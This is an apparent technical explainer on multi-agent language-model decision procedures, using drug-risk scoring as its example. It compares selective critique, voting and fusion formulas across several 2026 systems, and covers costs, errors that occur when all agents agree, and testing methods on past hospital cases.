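Having agents score each case independently before any discussion keeps them from following the first speaker and shows which cases they disagree on. Having them score again in private after the discussion makes it easier for an agent to keep an unpopular view, though it can't help an agent that has already come to agree with the majority. Combining the final scores with a formula stops one persuasive agent or a biased judge from deciding the result alone.

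Limiting critique to contested cases saves computing and can also prevent damage. The critic in the earlier example repairs 30% of wrong decisions and spoils 5% of right ones. If it reviews 1,000 cases of which 900 are already right, it repairs 30 decisions and spoils 45. Suppose that 40 of the 100 wrong decisions are among the 200 cases with the widest gaps between scores. If the critic reviews only those 200, it repairs 12 decisions and spoils 8. This is a net gain because the initial accuracy on those cases is 80%, below the critic's break-even point of 86%.

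The simplest measure of disagreement is the highest score minus the lowest. By this measure, 0.01 and 0.10 are close, although the second risk is ten times the first, so the difference in log-odds may work better for rare dangers. A doctor who withholds a drug when the risk score is above 0.30 could also ask for a critique whenever some scores are above that threshold and others are below it.

After a critique, the agents share evidence, and the formula that combines their final scores has to account for this. Corrected Bayesian pooling would count the shared evidence more than once, and would return 0.998 if all three agents reported 0.72. An average is safer unless each agent's new score reflects only its own evidence.

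### Systems that use parts of this procedure

Some systems follow this order but hold the exchange on every case. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) adapts the Delphi method, a long-established way of polling experts. Agents make independent estimates, and a mediator sends them an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments. The agents then revise their estimates, which are combined using a summary statistic, much as in the forecasting test by Schneider and Schramm.

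*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) tests AI agents in long, adversarial conversations. Three jurors, one strict, one lenient and one contrarian, then score the transcript from 0 to 10 on measures such as safety. Only if their highest and lowest scores on a measure differ by more than a set threshold do they read one another's reasoning and score that measure again. The final score is the median.

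The system also reports its confidence as 1 minus a tenth of the remaining gap. Scores of 4, 6 and 9 give a confidence of 0.5. If discussion moves them to 6, 6 and 7, confidence rises to 0.9 even though the median is still 6, so a designer should also record the original gap. Bousetouane's comparison of jurors that run on large and small models doesn't show whether the second round improves on the median of the first scores.

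CAMP, which Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026) describe in *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, decides which candidate diagnoses fit a hospital patient's record. An agent in the role of attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, makes a first judgement and picks three specialists to suit the case. Each specialist votes to keep or refuse each diagnosis, or abstains, and quotes evidence from the record. What happens next depends on the votes:

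- If the specialists who vote all agree and outnumber those who abstain, their verdict stands.
- If they agree but don't outnumber those who abstain, or if everyone abstains, the attending physician's first judgement stands.
- If some vote to keep the diagnosis and others to refuse it, the attending physician reads their reasons and decides.

In one case, two specialists rejected a diagnosis of mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no abscess or signs of wider inflammation. The third pointed to local redness and swelling, and the attending physician correctly agreed. The specialists never reply to one another, so CAMP uses arbitration where the hybrid procedure would use critique.

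The table shows F1 scores, which fall when a system misses correct diagnoses or accepts wrong ones.

| Model | Single agent | Majority vote | Best method other than CAMP | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 85.8 | 85.8 (majority vote) | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 76.5 (one agent reasoning step by step) | 82.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | 78.2 | 85.6 (a critic challenges the first answer) | 85.1 |

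With Llama, CAMP used about 15,500 tokens per record and the majority vote about 6,300. A different vote, over ten runs of one agent, used about 19,000 tokens and scored only 78.9. CAMP scored higher with fewer tokens, but this is weak evidence that it is better than repeated voting, because Lu and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness. Ten runs of the same prompt would then give almost identical answers, so voting over them would add little to a single run.

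*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to decide when to overturn a majority vote. Three models from different companies each answered 1,754 questions alone, then debated for two rounds and voted. The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them. A small program, trained on records of such debates, then decided whether to adopt the lone agent's answer. It used clues such as whether that agent had kept its position and how often the others had endorsed its reasoning.

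The program overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. GPT-4o, reading the same debates as a judge, made 70 correct changes and 94 wrong ones. The program was most reliable in school mathematics, where all 11 of its changes were right. However, He and colleagues tuned its threshold separately for each question set, using the same questions they used to score it. With the best single threshold for all the sets, the gain was 1.1 points. They also compared the program only with the vote after debate, so the result doesn't show whether the debate was worth holding.

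*SEPAL* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates critique from voting. Three agents each have a private critic and revise their answers up to four times without seeing the other pairs' work. Then only the three agents vote. Keeping the pairs isolated stops one bad argument from misleading all three voters. It would also stop the heart agent's entry from reaching the pharmacy agent, unless the heart agent were the pharmacy agent's critic.

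The vote was right 72.6% of the time before any criticism, 75.9% after one revision and 76.3% after four, averaged over five small models and five sets of questions. The first revision repaired 6.5% of all the group's answers and spoiled 3.2%, or about 24% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. At those rates, repairs and new errors would balance at a starting accuracy of about 84%. By the fourth revision, 7.8% of answers had been repaired and 4.1% spoiled, so new errors offset most of the later repairs.

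One revision by all three pairs takes nine model calls and four revisions take 27, compared with three calls for the opening vote. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare methods using the same amount of computation. The fair comparison for a single revision would have been a vote among nine independent answers.

### What happens at equal cost

None of these four systems has been soundly compared with plain fusion using the same amount of computation. A related system, described by Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, comes closer. In it, an agent asks for criticism when its answer is uncertain, judged by the probabilities the model gave to the words of that answer. They ran this process five times on each of 500 mathematics problems and took a vote.

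| Method | Tokens per problem | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs with critique when uncertain, then a vote | 5,400 | 88.0% |
| Vote over seven independent answers | 5,200 | 86.4% |
| Debate on every problem, then a vote | 11,800 | 74.8% |

The lead over the plain vote is only eight problems, on one set of questions with one model, so it could be luck. The much larger gap between the two uses of critique is better evidence that critiquing every case can be wasteful.

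*MADIAVE* (2025) compared debate and voting using the same number of calls for each. Its agents inferred unstated product features from pictures and text. Debate was right 87.9% of the time, versus 86.7% for a vote over ten independent answers, but it used more tokens.

A formula can also overturn wrong majorities without critique. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, sampled 128 answers per question from one small model and divided them into 16 groups. A group whose answers disagreed passed more of its voting weight to groups with similar reasoning. On 12,032 questions, this method was 42.2% accurate, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote on the same answers. A designer who compares critique only with a simple vote may therefore credit critique with gains that a better formula could achieve.

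### When the agents agree and are wrong

If all the agents make the same error, their scores agree and no critique is triggered. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often unanimous answers were wrong in a medical system that takes eight answers from one small model and looks for further evidence only if they differ. On a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers matched immediately in 59% of cases, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder exam, the answers matched immediately for 29% of questions, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

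Using different models doesn't remove the problem. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models was unanimous and wrong on 4 of 198 problems. On one of them, every model made the same modelling assumption and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. In the debates that He and colleagues studied, no agent ended with the right answer on about 275 questions, and only one agent did on 175.

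An agent's own confidence is also an imperfect trigger. The models Yoa and colleagues tested were wrong about one time in seven even when they were at least 99% sure of every part of their answer.

Agents can also agree because none of them has all the relevant evidence. Suppose the patient started a medicine last week that interacts dangerously with the new drug. The heart agent's notes mention the medicine, but the agent has no information about the interaction, and the medicine isn't on the pharmacy agent's list yet. All three scores could be close to the base rate of 0.15, so the procedure would skip the critique in a case where sharing evidence matters most. Agents with separate files should therefore exchange short lists of important facts on every case, whatever their scores.

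When Wang and colleagues asked the model to challenge 746 unanimous answers, the instruction alone didn't change the majority answer in any of them. When they instead used a neutral instruction and added documents retrieved to support other answers, the majority answer changed in 12.0% of the cases where it had been wrong and 3.6% of those where it had been right.

Despite those rates, replacing answers automatically would do harm, because 646 of the 746 answers were right to begin with and the documents overturned about 23 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The changes are more useful as a warning, and a system could refer those cases to a doctor. About a third of the answers that changed had been wrong, compared with 13.4% of all the unanimous answers. The version of this check that Wang and colleagues timed took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of 72 seconds for the original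 answers.

A safeguard that takes less work is to send a random sample of agreed cases to a reviewer that hasn't seen the earlier reasoning. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a system for finding software faults, three agents all misread the same specification and got the data storage order wrong. A stronger agent that started afresh noticed the mistake. Random checks will miss most shared errors, though. If 60 of 800 agreed decisions are wrong, a sample of 40 will include about three of them.

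### What one round of critique costs

Suppose one independent call counts as 1 unit and reading another agent's message adds half a unit. The pharmacy agent's opening judgement is the proposal, and the heart and kidney agents criticise it.

| Stage | Calls | Messages read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three opening judgements | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Two critiques | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The proposer's reply | 1 | 2 | 2 |
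| Three fresh scores | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 9 | 12 | 15 |

For the fresh scores, the pharmacy agent reads both critiques, while each critic reads the proposal, the other critique and the reply. A case with critique costs 15 units, five times as much as three independent calls. If a share *q* of cases goes to critique, the average cost is

3 + 12*q*.

If a fifth of cases are contested, the hybrid uses an average of 5.4 units per case, 1.8 times as many as fusion alone. Over 1,000 cases, fusion alone uses 3,000 units, the hybrid 5,400 and critique on every case 15,000. Sending a random 5% of the agreed cases to critique as well would raise the hybrid's average to about 5.9 units.

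A fair test therefore compares the hybrid with a formula applied to five or six independent scores, and constant critique with a formula applied to 15. If the patient files are very long, the messages add little to each call, and a case with critique takes closer to nine units. Further rounds would use more, so a stopping rule helps. *HCP-MAD* stops a debate between two agents when they keep repeating their different answers or keep swapping them, and then passes the case to its next stage.

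### Testing the options on past cases

A builder can compare these methods on past cases with known outcomes. Each agent should receive its file as it stood on the day of the decision, because later entries could reveal the outcome. The builder uses some of the cases to choose the best agent, the formula and the threshold for critique, and compares the methods on the rest.

| Method | Cost per case | What it helps to show |
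|---|---|---|
| Best single agent | 1 | Whether the team is worth having |
| Each fusion rule, one score per agent | 3 | Which formula suits these agents |
| Best fusion rule, five scores per agent | 15 | What extra computing achieves without discussion |
| Two-round discussion without critique | 9 | The effect of reading other answers |
| Critique on every case | 15 | The effect of looking for faults |
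| Hybrid | 5.4 if a fifth of cases are contested | Whether selective critique keeps the benefit |

Most of this requires no extra model calls once the builder has stored the results. The builder can test every fusion rule on the same opening scores. The hybrid uses the critique result on contested cases and the fused opening scores on the rest, so the builder can try many thresholds without running the agents again. Fusing two of the five stored scores from each agent gives a method to compare with the hybrid that uses roughly the same amount of compute.

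For each method, the builder should compare the final decision with the one from the fused opening scores, and count repaired and spoiled decisions separately. A method that repairs 30 decisions and spoils 28 has the same net gain as one that repairs 4 and spoils 2, but it puts far more patients at risk of a new mistake. The builder should also separate missed harms from drugs withheld needlessly, and report contested and agreed cases separately. The builder can use average log loss to check whether the probabilities improved as well as the decisions.

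Small differences between two methods should be tested using only the cases where they disagree. Sakai and colleagues used McNemar's test, which checks whether one method wins more of these cases than chance would explain. On the 8,099 questions without a near-unanimous vote, their formula was right and the majority wrong 366 times, and the reverse happened 185 times, a split far too uneven to be luck. A hospital will usually have fewer cases, and if the hybrid beats the average on 20 patients and loses on 10, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

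Past records also have a gap that more cases won't fill. The hospital knows whether the drug harmed the patients who took it, but not whether it would have harmed those whose doctors withheld it. If doctors mostly withheld the drug from patients at obvious risk, the hospital will learn little from the test about how well each method handles such patients.
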